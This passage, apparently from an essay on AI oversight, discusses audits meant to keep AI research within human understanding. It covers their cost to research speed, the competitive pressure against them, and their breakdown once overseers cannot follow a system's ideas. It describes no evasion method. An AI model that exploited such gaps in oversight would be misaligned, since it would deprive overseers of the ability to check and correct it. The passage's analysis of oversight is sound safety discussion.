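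Such audits would limit how far AI work could get ahead of human understanding. They would slow research, so a company might not adopt them unless its competitors did too. They would work only while people could still understand the research given enough time. If even the most capable overseers could not understand a system's best ideas, the company would have to choose between giving up those ideas and trusting a checker it could not fully test.
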